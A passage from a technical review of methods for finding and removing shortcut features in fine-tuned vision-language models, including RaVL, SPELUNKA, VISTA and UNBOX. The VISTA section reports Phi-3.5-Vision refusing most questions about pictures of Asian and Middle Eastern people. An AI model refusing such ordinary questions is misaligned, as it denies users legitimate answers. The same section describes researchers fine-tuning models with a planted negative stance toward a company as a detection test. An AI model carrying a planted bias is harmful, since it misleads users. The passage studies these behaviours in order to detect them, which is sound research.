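| Performance gap without the weight | 21.2 | 55.0 |
| Weighted performance gap | 40.9 | 66.7 |
| Weighted gap after the influence cut-off | 46.0 | 83.3 |

The weight made the biggest difference overall, probably because a cluster that appears in only two or three images of a class can have a large gap by chance. The influence score mattered more for the strongest shortcuts.

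These tests were easier than a real audit in two ways. In the test sets, the planted feature was not correlated with the class, so there were enough exceptions to compare. For the photographs, Varma and colleagues also gave every method COCO's annotated boxes around the objects. The planted feature was one of those objects, so some regions framed it exactly. An auditor without annotations would have to use proposed boxes or equal quarters of the image, which might cut a flower in half or include the butterfly above it. The tests on digits and clothes did use quarters, but a red rectangle on a simple picture is easier to isolate.

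### Was the comparison fair?

All the methods received the same regions and vectors as inputs, but the task suited RaVL better. George, Domino and Distilling Failures search for groups of images with many errors, while the test required them to identify the image region that causes those errors.

When a model relies on flowers to recognise butterflies, most of the butterflies it misclassifies are in photographs without flowers. A method that looks for regions typical of those photographs will therefore tend to find leaves, sky or fences rather than the flowers. The stronger the shortcut, the fewer misclassified photographs contain flowers, which may be why Distilling Failures scored worse than random for the strongest shortcuts.

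The results are good evidence that giving regions to an older method doesn't make it a detector of shortcut features. They don't show how well an auditor would do by running Domino on whole images and looking through the groups. RaVL's advantage may also depend on the task. In the image-search tests in *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an adapted version of Domino usually outscored RaVL with quarters.

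### Signs and fast food

Varma and colleagues also applied RaVL to 12 existing models, including the PubMedCLIP model that did better on enlarged hearts when metal clips were visible. They tested ten of the 12, all general CLIP-type models, on SUN397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. This time they used proposed boxes instead of true ones.

For one version of CLIP, the top cluster contained shop signs with text. The model's accuracy on fast-food restaurants was 48.2 percentage points higher when such a sign was visible. In other models, accuracy on indoor pubs was 24.3 points higher when people were visible, and accuracy on restaurant patios was 23.3 points higher when chairs were.

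It is debatable whether the sign is a shortcut, since people also use signs to recognize restaurants, and a sign with the restaurant's name is good evidence. It would be a problem if the model labelled any building with a shop sign as a fast-food restaurant. CLIP may also be reading the words. *From What to How* (2025) searched for internal components of CLIP that contribute more than expected to confident ImageNet predictions. Inspecting them by hand revealed over 220 failure cases, and text inside the image was one of the four recurring causes.

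Varma and colleagues conclude that all 12 models show evidence of shortcuts, because the top cluster's performance gap was above zero in every model. This is weak evidence, since the gap is a sum of absolute differences, which is almost always above zero. The SUN397 test set has 50 photographs per class. Suppose a cluster appears in 5 of them in each of 200 classes, and the model is right 60% of the time with or without it. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 7, compared with the average of 9.9 they report for the top clusters. An auditor could estimate the chance level by randomly reassigning the cluster to photographs within each class and recalculating the gap.

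A gap too large to be chance may still have a cause other than a shortcut. *Concept Regions Matter* examines the animal photographs that Wang and colleagues sorted by background, on which CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. The researchers grouped similar patches within each image, hid one group at a time, and measured how much the image's match with the model's answer fell. By this test, the background accounted for similar proportions in both sets, 6.23% and 7.26%. Many more of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

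Hiding a region gives more direct evidence than RaVL's influence score, which measures how well the region fits the wrong answer but doesn't test what happens without it. After RaVL finds a flower cluster, an auditor could hide the flowers in the 14 misclassified beetle photographs. If most answers changed to "beetle", the flowers would be a much more likely cause of the errors.

### Grouping errors by concept

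Recent methods try to explain a group of errors in words. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Every wrong class prediction therefore comes from a wrongly predicted concept or from how the model combines the concepts.

CB-SLICE first switches each predicted concept on and off to find the ones that most affect the wrong answers. It then groups the misclassified images by their predictions for those concepts. Finally, it describes each group using the concepts that, if changed, would do the most to move an image out of that group.

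The researchers tested whether the method could recover known weak groups, such as waterbirds on land. These figures show the percentage of the ten most typical images in a matching group that belonged to the known group. All the methods used the same concept bottleneck models, and the ranges cover two ways of training them:

| | CB-SLICE | Domino | George |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78–83% | 62–72% | 18–22% |
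| CelebA | 84–92% | 63–64% | 41–49% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 82–91% | 70–86% | 83–84% |

Domino and George did much better here than in the tests with regions, at least on some datasets. This suggests that they can find weak groups of images even if they can't isolate the feature responsible.

On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE found a group of landbirds on water that the model had called waterbirds. The model had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for this group, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds. The combination of size and background explains the errors better than the background alone, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. An auditor who knew the dataset would probably have blamed only the background.

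However, CB-SLICE needs concept labels to train the model. For Waterbirds, these labels covered 112 concepts describing the birds, plus the background, so somebody had already named the feature that the method was supposed to find. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete concept lists may make the method less effective, and they did not test it on models fine-tuned with image-text pairs.

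Other methods get their candidate explanations from language. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to help propose reasons for errors in finding and outlining objects, then checks those reasons with statistical tests. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses the reports or other records that accompany medical test images. Reports could help reveal a shortcut based on chest drains, which they often mention, but not one based on a feature they omit.

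### Shortcuts that the test set cannot reveal

RaVL looks for features that occupy part of an image. Varma and colleagues note that it is not designed for features such as brightness or a person's gender, which don't belong to one region. It would probably also miss the compression and camera traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied, because those traces affect the whole image.

The feature also has to appear in the test images. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on hospital X-rays, where many patients have chest drains, and tests it on X-rays from a screening clinic, where no patients have them. The team will have no cluster of drains to examine, however much the model relies on them. The labels must also include the affected class. Without a "moth" class, the test cannot show that the model has linked moths with lamps.

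The most likely problem in practice is a test set with the same correlation as the training data. Suppose 180 of the 200 test butterflies have flowers and 20 do not, with the same accuracies as before. The weight for butterflies falls from 1 to 0.2, which reduces their weighted gap from 0.5 to 0.1. The flower cluster's score falls from 0.6 to 0.2 although the model hasn't changed, so other clusters may rank above it. If every butterfly has flowers, there are no butterflies without flowers to compare them with, and the weight is zero.

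A team that tests on a random part of its own collection will usually have this problem. If 1% of the butterfly images have no flowers, the team would have to label about 2,000 of them to get 20 exceptions. Varma and colleagues avoided the problem by building test sets without the correlation, and Jain and colleagues balanced their main CelebA validation set by age and gender. Both teams could do this because they already knew what to balance.

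An auditor who doesn't know the feature can instead collect test images from another source, such as a different photographer, season or hospital. These are more likely to include butterflies on fences and hands. They may also differ in lighting, camera or species, so a drop in overall accuracy would not by itself point to a shortcut. The auditor still has to compare images with and without flowers within the new set.

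## What can an audit find with no labels at all?

Without class labels, an auditor cannot calculate which of a model's answers are wrong. But the auditor can see which images the model ranks highest for a word, what it writes about an image, and how both change after fine-tuning. These observations can show that a model favours images of butterflies on flowers, but not whether that preference is a mistake.

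### Using another model's captions

SPELUNKA, the method of Parent and colleagues, audits scoring models such as CLIP. A second model describes the images, and the auditor checks which of the things it describes are unusually common among the images that the audited model ranks highest. For the word "butterfly", the steps are:

1. Collect images of butterflies. The original tests used up to 2,000 images per concept.
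2. Have a captioning model describe each image.
3. Have a language model list the objects and attributes in each caption, such as "flower" or "white background", and merge different words for the same thing.
4. Rank the images by how well they fit the text "butterfly", using the model under audit.
5. For each item on the list, subtract its frequency in the whole set from its frequency among the top-ranked images.

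To avoid reporting differences due to chance, Parent and colleagues recalculated each difference on 1,000 random resamples of the images. They kept an item if the 95% confidence interval excluded zero and, in most tests, the difference was at least five percentage points.

The first step partly depends on labels. In a collection of mixed animals, even a perfect model would rank the butterflies first, so flowers would be over-represented among the top images because butterflies sit on them. Restricting the set to butterflies removes this effect. Parent and colleagues could do this because their datasets already had categories such as "TV" and "jewelry". A team with only captions would have to search them for butterflies, which would miss some butterfly images and include some without butterflies.

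### What SPELUNKA found

The tests covered five public models, none fine-tuned for a specialist domain. When one of them, AIMv2, searched FairFace, a collection of face photographs, for "person", Asian women were 18.7 points more common in the top results than in the whole set, and smiling people were 12.3 points more common. Every photograph shows a person, so the query doesn't justify either difference.

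Parent and colleagues then checked 15 such associations on a second collection of faces, and 14 had the same direction. The exception was one CLIP model's bias against smiling faces, which went from −8.7 points to +2.0. Some of the others nearly vanished, such as a bias toward shirts that fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. This much agreement in direction is unlikely to be chance, but it could come from captioning errors that are the same in both collections.

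In another test, half of the TV photographs were turned grey, and all of them were ranked by how well they fitted the word "expensive". None of the top 20 was grey. If the model had ignored colour, the probability of this would have been about one in a million. The evidence from Waterbirds is weaker. The generated captions often mentioned water and trees, which shows that the captioner describes backgrounds but not that the audited model relies on them.

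The main comparison with other methods measured how well a method's findings predict which images rank in the top 5%. For SPELUNKA, the predictors were the similarities between an image and the most over- or under-represented items. These are the AUCs (which the paper calls AUROC), with an adapted version of Domino for comparison:

| Number of predictors | SPELUNKA, average of six queries | Domino, average of six queries | SPELUNKA, jewellery | Domino, jewellery |
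|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

With two items, the jewellery result was no better than guessing, within its margin of error. An auditor who read only the top of that list would have learned little about the ranking.

The 0.93 also doesn't measure how many of the items are shortcuts. "Necklace" could predict the ranking for "jewelry" very well because a necklace is jewelry. Parent and colleagues leave it to people to judge which associations are harmful or out of place.

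### Can a biased captioner reverse the finding?

Captioners make mistakes and leave things out, so the frequencies in step 5 are not the true ones. Parent and colleagues prove that this need not change the direction of a difference. Let $p$ be the true share of images with flowers. The hit rate $\alpha$ is the probability that the caption mentions a flower when there is one, and the false-alarm rate $\beta$ is the probability that it mentions one when there isn't. The expected share of captions that mention a flower is

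$$o=\alpha p+\beta(1-p)=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

If both rates are the same for the top-ranked images as for the whole set, $\beta$ cancels when we subtract:

$$o_{\text{top}}-o_{\text{all}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,(p_{\text{top}}-p_{\text{all}})$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, true frequencies of 30% and 50% appear as 25% and 35%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 10 but keeps its sign, as it does on average whenever $\alpha>\beta$.

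With a limited number of images, chance can still flip the sign. If 100 of 2,000 images count as top-ranked, the paper's theorem guarantees the right sign with 95% probability only when the expected observed difference exceeds 15 points, which in this example requires a true difference of more than 30 points. This threshold is conservative, and smaller differences will often have the right sign too.

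The proof doesn't help with a feature that the captioner never names. Both rates are then zero, so the observed difference is also zero, however strongly the model prefers the feature. Captioners learn largely from text that people wrote, so they are likely to omit what people omit. If reports never mention a surgeon's skin markings, a captioner trained on such reports may not mention them either, and the audit would then miss them for the same reason they were hidden in the training data. Parent and colleagues got similar results from three captioners and suggest combining several, but captioners with similar training can have the same gaps.

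The argument also fails if the hit rate differs between the top-ranked images and the rest. The images that best fit "butterfly" may be sharp close-ups, where a flower is easier to recognize. The second row of this table is the case that the theorem covers, and the last two rows are cases it does not:

| | True share with flowers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Captions that mention flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
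| All images | 30% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Top-ranked, same hit rate | 50% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 35% |
| Top-ranked, higher hit rate | 30% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 31% |
| Top-ranked, higher hit rate and fewer flowers | 25% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 27.5% |

In the third row, the model has no preference for flowers, but they appear over-represented by six points, which passes the five-point cut-off. In the fourth, the model prefers butterflies without flowers, but the audit reports that it prefers butterflies with them. The error can also hide a real preference if the captioner tends to leave flowers out of its captions for typical butterfly pictures. A person can check a finding by counting how many of 100 top-ranked images and 100 random ones show flowers, which requires labelling only the one feature the audit has already suggested.

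### Comparing several models' answers

For models that write text rather than rank images, *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) compares several models' answers to the same questions about the same images to find a model that always gives one answer while the others do not.

They chose 19 sensitive topics, including ethnic groups, companies and political issues. For each topic, they generated 10 images and wrote 10 neutral questions, and each model answered every combination 10 times. A language model then grouped answers with the same meaning. The suspicion score for one model on one image and question is

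$$S=\text{confidence}\times\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}(P,\,P_{\text{others}})}{\ln 2}}$$

Confidence is 1 when all ten answers mean the same thing and falls as they spread over more meanings. $P$ is the share of the model's answers with each meaning, $P_{\text{others}}$ is the average for the other models, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Its square root is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

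Suppose one model describes a restaurant chain as exploitative in all ten of its answers. If half of the other models' answers also describe it that way, the score is 0.56. If 40% do, the score is 0.63, which is above the 0.6 cut-off for human review.

To test the method on a known case, Liao and colleagues fine-tuned three models to be negative about a company. Each training set had 100 images of the company, with questions and critical answers, plus 100 examples on other subjects. The share of negative answers about the company rose from an average of 7% to 85% for LLaVA-1.5, from 6% to 56% for Qwen2-VL and from 5% to 71% for InternVL2. Answers about the other four companies hardly changed.

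VISTA flagged 14 of the 15 models with a planted stance. It also flagged 1 of the 15 original models and 2 of 15 that Liao and colleagues had fine-tuned in the same way on neutral answers. The neutral models are an important control, because they show that the method was not merely detecting fine-tuning. (The paper also reports a recall of 91.6%, which does not match 14 out of 15, so the exact detection rate is uncertain.)

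In six existing models, the method found 142 suspicious cases, or 1.2% of all combinations of model, image and question. Human reviewers confirmed 137 of them, but the number of cases the method missed is unknown. LLaVA-NeXT accounted for 84 of the 142, including some in which it linked people's appearance to their character. Phi-3.5-Vision refused to answer 64.7% of questions about pictures of Asian people and 49.1% of those about pictures of Middle Eastern people.

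VISTA would miss a shortcut that nobody suspects, because an auditor has to choose the topics for the images and questions. It would also miss a bias that all the models share, because the score would stay low. All six models were moderately negative about government surveillance, for example, and VISTA did not flag them. Models that learned from similar web pages may likewise all link butterflies with flowers. The method is therefore better suited to finding an association that one model learned from a fine-tuning set the others have not seen.

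### Searching with output probabilities

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses only the probability that a classifier gives to each class, without a dataset or access to the model's internal workings. The search starts with a description such as "a picture of a bird", which an image generator draws. The classifier returns its probability for the chosen class, and two language models use the change in that probability to critique and rewrite the description. After up to 1,000 rounds, the method returns the words whose pictures score highest.

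For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, the high-scoring pictures for landbirds often contained a branch, and those for waterbirds often contained water. Carnemolla and colleagues then used such descriptions to sort the training images into groups for group-robust training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6%, compared with 89.9% using true subgroup labels and 62.6% with ordinary training. On CelebA, the groups worked as well as the true labels. In an ImageNet classifier, the search for "snorkel" led to water, waves and sea animals.

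These results come from ordinary image classifiers, not vision-language models, though the same search could run on CLIP's zero-shot probabilities. The image generator is also a source of error. If it draws water whenever the description mentions a waterbird, water will appear in the high-scoring pictures even if the classifier ignores it. Scoring a picture of water without a bird would be a better test of whether the classifier relies on water.

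The search works poorly when the feature is hard to describe. It had trouble with howler monkeys, which ImageNet often shows among dense leaves with subtle textures. Traces left by cameras or compression would probably be harder still. The search is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per round on two high-end GPUs, or up to four hours per class. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the same group, also needs no dataset, but it needs the model's weights to calculate how to improve the description.

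### Do explanation methods reveal unknown shortcuts?

An auditor with access to the weights can also use explanation methods, which try to show why a model gave an answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds:

- Feature attribution produces a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the answer.
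- Concept activation measures how sensitive the answer is to a concept that the user has defined with examples.
- Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the answer.

Classifiers were trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs after a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background was planted in one class. A model counted as relying on the planted signal if adding it to images from other classes switched more than 85% of the model's answers to the class where the signal had been planted.

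When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes, but not the blur. Someone who doesn't know about the tag may examine only images without it. On such images, none of the methods reliably distinguished a model that relied on the signal from one that did not.

Heat maps also gave false alarms. For the dog photographs, the researchers compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The average similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that did not, so a bright area on the tag was poor evidence of a shortcut.

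Two hundred people then rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a model for use. Those who did not know about possible planted signals gave a flawed model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations made them less confident in the model but did not lead them to reject it. Among those who did know about possible planted signals, only the people using concept activation rejected the flawed model, with a median rating of 2.

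Later evidence is mixed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may work even for unknown signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy, which groups a model's heat maps to find images that the model classifies for different reasons. SpRAy struggled when features were complex and when very few images broke the correlation, and fine-tuning data often has both problems.

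The most encouraging result comes from *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), which describes a method that looks for concepts that recur across many explanations. The classifiers learned four of five planted correlations as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four and described the other, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It gave no false alarms. This suggests that comparing many explanations can work better than inspecting them one at a time, though the test covered only four shortcuts, all in audio classifiers.

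### The same data with two meanings

Even if we could perfectly measure what a model relies on, image-text pairs alone wouldn't determine which features are incidental. Suppose we record whether each image shows an insect, whether it shows a flower, and whether its caption contains the word "butterfly". A feature matches the word if both are present or both are absent.

The pairs could come from a nature site, where "butterfly" refers to the insect. The captions are careless, so the insect matches the word in 75% of pairs. The flower is incidental but matches the word in 85%, independently of whether the insect does. Alternatively, the pairs could come from a gardening site, where "butterfly" is short for butterfly bush, a flowering shrub. Now the flower is the core feature and matches the word in 85% of pairs, while the insect is incidental and matches in 75%. Both sites produce the same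 data:

| What matches the word | Nature site | Gardening site |
|---|---|---|
| Insect and flower | 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% | 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% |
| Insect only | 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25% | 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25% |
| Flower only | 0.25 × 0.85 = 21.25% | 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% | 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75% |

A model that relies on the flower has learned a shortcut on the first site and the right meaning on the second. More pairs would only make the estimates of these percentages more precise.

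The numbers come from *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), which used digits and colours instead of insects and flowers. *ZIN* also proves a more general result. Under a mild condition, whenever a collection of images and labels mixes several sources, another process with different core features would produce exactly the same data.

They demonstrated the problem with two sets of coloured digits. In one, the label depended on the digit's shape, and in the other, on its colour. The test images reversed the usual relationship between the label and the incidental feature:

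| Method | Uses the source of each image | Accuracy when shape is the core feature | Accuracy when colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the sources | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which looks for stable relationships | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL looks successful on the first set because its built-in assumption happens to hold there. On the second, the same assumption leads it to the wrong feature.

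Lin and colleagues describe three kinds of extra information that can break the tie:

- **The source of each image.** Suppose the pairs come from two photographers. If the insect matches the word in 75% of both photographers' pairs, while the flower matches in 80% of one's and 90% of the other's, the insect has the more stable relationship with the word. If the flower matches in 85% of both and the insect in 80% and 70%, the flower does. Both cases give the same totals when the two photographers contribute equally.
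- **Another record, such as the date or location.** Their method uses it to infer groups in which the relationships differ. The record has to be related to those differences, so a random file number would not help.
- **An explicit assumption.** Some methods assume, for example, that an ordinary model relies mainly on incidental features. The result is then only as reliable as the assumption.

The theorem is about images with labels, and captions contain more information than labels. If one caption says "butterfly bush", a reader can tell which site it came from, but only by knowing what the words mean, and that knowledge also comes from outside the image-text pairs.

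A stable correlation can still be a shortcut. Chest drains may appear with collapsed lungs equally often at every hospital, but because drains are a treatment, they don't help a model find untreated patients. An auditor therefore also needs a statement of what the model is for.

### Did the fine-tuning data cause it?

If an audit finds that a fine-tuned model relies on flowers, the model may have learned this shortcut from the fine-tuning data, or it may have had it before fine-tuning. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on COCO photographs in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on pictures of dogs and cats without any people. These pictures could not have taught the model to link people with dogs, yet adding people to the test images still strongly affected its answers.

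A linear classifier illustrates why. For an image with features $x$ and label $y$, each training step changes the weights $w$ in proportion to

$$(y-\hat{y})\,x$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted probability. If no fine-tuning image contains a person, that entry of $x$ is always zero, so the weight for people never changes.

The same thing happened without a planted correlation. Models trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten classes, remained sensitive to yellow circles, which resemble ImageNet's tennis balls. CIFAR-10 has no tennis balls, and models trained on it from scratch did not show this sensitivity.

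Fine-tuning can also remove a shortcut. Salman and colleagues planted a yellow square in the original training data, then spread it evenly across the classes of the fine-tuning data. The model stopped relying on the square when they retrained all the layers, but retraining only the last layer was not enough. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) found that modestly changing the strength of a correlation in the fine-tuning data cut one model's bias almost in half without reducing its accuracy.

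An auditor therefore needs to run the same test on the model before and after fine-tuning. SPELUNKA is convenient for this because both models can rank the same images with the same captions. Suppose that captions mention flowers for 50% of the butterflies:

| | Top-ranked images whose captions mention flowers | Over-representation |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 55% | 5 points |
| After fine-tuning | 80% | 30 points |

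Fine-tuning added 25 points, and the original model accounts for the other 5. If the result were 30 points both before and after fine-tuning, there would be no reason to attribute it to the new data. To show that the correlation caused the 25-point increase, the auditor would also need a copy fine-tuned on balanced data, as in the proposed test with kitchens and refrigerators.

Other methods search for changes without a feature specified in advance. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) broke down the internal activity of text-generating models into many features and compared these with the features of the original language model. Between 5% and 20% of the features had changed substantially and responded to images. They narrowed these down by comparing questions about a chosen subject with ordinary questions. For spatial relations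 in one model, this left about 1,400 features out of 416,000. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut would not know which subject to choose.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the scores that a language model gives to possible next words before and after fine-tuning. They identified more than a third of the planted biases without testing for specific ones. But such comparisons can pick up the wrong change. In an experiment in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), fine-tuning had taught a model to assume that its user was female. Both methods tested missed this and instead reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was true but a side effect. Both studies used text-only tasks, so they are indirect evidence about shortcuts in images.

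### What each method needs and returns

The methods below differ in the labels and access they require.

| Method | Labels | What else it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | Class and subgroup | The model's answers | Accuracy for each labelled group |
| Object search by Yang and colleagues | Class | An object detector and a list of objects | Objects ranked by their effect on accuracy |
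| RaVL | Class | The model's image encoder | Groups of image regions linked to errors |
| Domino | Class | The model's predictions and a separate CLIP-type model | Groups of similar images with similar errors |
| SPELUNKA | None, but the images must show one concept | The model's scores, a captioner and a language model | Named features that are over- or under-represented in top results |
| VISTA | None | A choice of topics and answers from several models | Cases where one model is consistent but unlike the others |
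| UNBOX | None | Class probabilities, an image generator and language models | Words whose pictures score highly for a class |
| DEXTER | None | The model's weights, an image generator and a language model | A written description of what raises the score for a class |
| Heat maps | None | Usually the model's weights, and images that contain the suspected feature | The parts of each image that influenced the answer |
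| Concept activation | Examples of the suspected feature | The model's weights | How sensitive an answer is to that feature |
| Before-and-after comparison | Depends on the test | The original and fine-tuned models | How much the result changed during fine-tuning |

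## Can a shortcut be trained away without labels?

Retraining can weaken a shortcut in a model fine-tuned on free text, but it needs some record of each image's class and of where the incidental feature appears. Repair methods therefore start by creating these missing labels, and the quality of the labels limits how well the repair can work. Repairing models that write text also requires labels. For example, the unlearning method PURGE needed a list of the objects in each image.

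### Making labels from captions and regions

RaVL's second stage starts from the top-ranked cluster that its first stage found in the labelled test images. Suppose this cluster contains flowers. Varma and colleagues use it to label the fine-tuning data in two steps:

1. They search each caption for the class names used in the test set, so "Butterfly on a thistle" gets the class "butterfly".
2. They cut each image into proposed regions and assign each region to one of the existing clusters. Regions in the flower cluster count as spurious.

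They then fine-tune the model with CLIP's loss plus two new terms for each image $i$:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\lambda)\sum_i\left(L_R^i+L_A^i\right),\qquad \lambda=0.8$$

Let $y_i$ be the class name from the caption, $R_i$ the image's other regions, and $S$ all the spurious regions in the batch. The fit between a region $r$ and a class name $y$ is $\sigma(r,y)=e^{\mathrm{sim}(r,y)/\tau}$, and $\sigma_{\max}(R,y)$ is the best fit among the regions in $R$. The new terms are

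$$L_R^i=-\log\frac{\sigma_{\max}(R_i,y_i)}{\sum_{y}\sigma_{\max}(R_i,y)+\sum_{r\in S}\max_{y}\sigma(r,y)}$$

$$L_A^i=-\log\frac{\sigma_{\max}(R_i,y_i)}{\sigma_{\max}(R_i,y_i)+\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}\sigma_{\max}(R_j,y_i)+\sum_{r\in S}\sigma(r,y_i)}$$

where $y$ runs over the class names in the batch. Both terms pull the best-fitting ordinary region towards the right class name. $L_R$ compares that name with the other class names, and $L_A$ compares the region with regions from images of other classes. The last sum in each denominator pushes the flowers away. Only the best-fitting region counts in the numerator, because many ordinary regions, such as leaves, don't show the animal.

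In an invented example, a batch has one photograph of a butterfly on a flower and another of a lizard on a rock, and $\tau=0.1$. The butterfly region has a similarity of 0.3 to "butterfly" and 0.1 to "lizard", and the lizard region has a similarity of 0.1 to "butterfly". The flower region has a similarity of 0.4 to "butterfly" and 0 to "lizard". For the butterfly photograph, both fractions are $e^3/(e^3+e^1+e^4)=0.26$, so each term is 1.35. If training lowers the flower's similarity to "butterfly" to 0.1, both fractions rise to 0.79 and each term falls to 0.24.

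CLIP's loss still uses whole images and full captions, so it still rewards the model for using flowers. The new terms work against that reward but don't remove it.

### Results on photographs

Varma and colleagues tested the repair on models fine-tuned on COCO photographs with their original captions. These are the averages for the 106 models where discovery had worked best, with at least nine of the ten top-ranked regions correct:

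| | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 31.0% | 64.6% |
| Upsampling | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| Group-robust training with CLIP's loss | 31.1% | 68.8% |
| RaVL | 40.8% | 70.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of 8.2% is a relative gain over upsampling, a method that uses images from rare groups more often during training. Accuracy on the worst group was 40.8% after the repair and 37.7% with upsampling, a difference of about 3 percentage points. The repaired models still misclassified most images in that group. The tasks had two to five classes, so random guessing would get 20% to 50% right.

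Upsampling with the labels RaVL inferred produced 6.7 of the 9.8 points that separate RaVL from standard fine-tuning, so the labels seem to account for more of the gain than the new loss does. But using these labels doesn't always help, since group-robust training also used them and hardly changed worst-group accuracy.

The starting model also mattered. RaVL beat upsampling by 4.7 points for CLIP RN101 but by only 0.6 for RN50.

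Varma and colleagues report repair results only for models where discovery had succeeded. Their wider set of 192 models includes another 86 in which seven or eight of the top ten regions were correct. The published averages imply that worst-group accuracy in these 86 was about 37.0% with RaVL and 37.9% with upsampling, so the advantage of the new loss disappeared when discovery was only slightly less accurate. They give no repair results for the other 171 models fine-tuned on photographs. A team with an unknown shortcut can't count its correct regions, so it wouldn't know which of these results to expect.

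### Naming the feature in words

Yang and colleagues rely on a person to confirm that a feature is incidental, then use its name in the repair. They add terms to CLIP's loss that all have the same form:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{p'\in P}e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,p')/\tau}+\sum_{q\in Q}e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,q)/\tau}}$$

Here $a$ is the vector of an image or text, $P$ contains the vectors it should resemble, $p$ is one of these, and $Q$ contains the vectors it should differ from. There are four versions:

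- **Image class.** Images of waterbirds move closer together and away from images of landbirds.
- **Text class.** Differently worded texts about waterbirds move closer together and away from texts about landbirds.
- **Image background.** Waterbirds on water move closer together and away from waterbirds on land and from all landbirds.
- **Text background.** Texts are grouped in the same way, by class and background.

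The image-background term requires a background label for every image, while the text-background term requires only the feature's name. However, the text-background term depends on the model already linking that name with the feature's appearance. Yang and colleagues expect it to work less well for rare or specialist features, which would probably include the marks surgeons draw on skin.

They tested both options on Waterbirds, each combined with the two class terms. The last column is a heat-map score for the worst group, explained below:

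| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, ResNet-50 | Worst-group accuracy, ViT-L/14 | Heat-map score, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 34.0% | 0.479 |
| Ordinary classification loss | 54.4% | 58.1% | 0.139 |
| CLIP's loss | 77.1% | 89.7% | 0.128 |
| Group-robust training | 73.7% | 90.8% | 0.274 |
| With text-background term | 77.5% | 89.7% | 0.499 |
| With image-background term | 77.5% | 90.5% | 0.587 |

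The abstract reports gains of 23 and 32 points over the ordinary classification loss. Most of that improvement came from using CLIP's loss. The new terms added only 0.4 points for ResNet-50 and at most 0.8 for ViT-L/14.

The captions were also templates made from class labels. When Varma and colleagues applied the method to the 106 models trained on real captions, worst-group accuracy was 30.7%, slightly below that of standard fine-tuning. They had frozen the text encoder and used only the image terms, so this didn't test the full method.

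The heat maps changed more than the accuracy did. Yang and colleagues measured how well the map for each class overlapped a box around the bird, and calculated

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{overlap for the right class}}{\text{overlap for the right class}+\text{highest overlap for a wrong class}}$$

The score is 0.5 if the two maps overlap the bird equally well. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 with CLIP's loss raised worst-group accuracy by 32 points but lowered this score from 0.479 to 0.128. The accuracy gain alone would suggest that fine-tuning had removed much of the shortcut, but the heat maps suggest that the model still relied on something other than the bird. The maps are weak evidence by themselves, given the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found. For ViT-L/14, the scores were also nearly the same with and without the new terms.

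### Inferring the subgroups

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) infers subgroups from the mistakes of a deliberately biased classifier. Each training image needs a class label but not a subgroup label. The method leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and has three steps.

**Project.** The first step removes from each image vector the directions of the class names. If the rows of $Z$ are the text vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird", the image vector $x$ becomes

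$$x'=x-Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Zx$$

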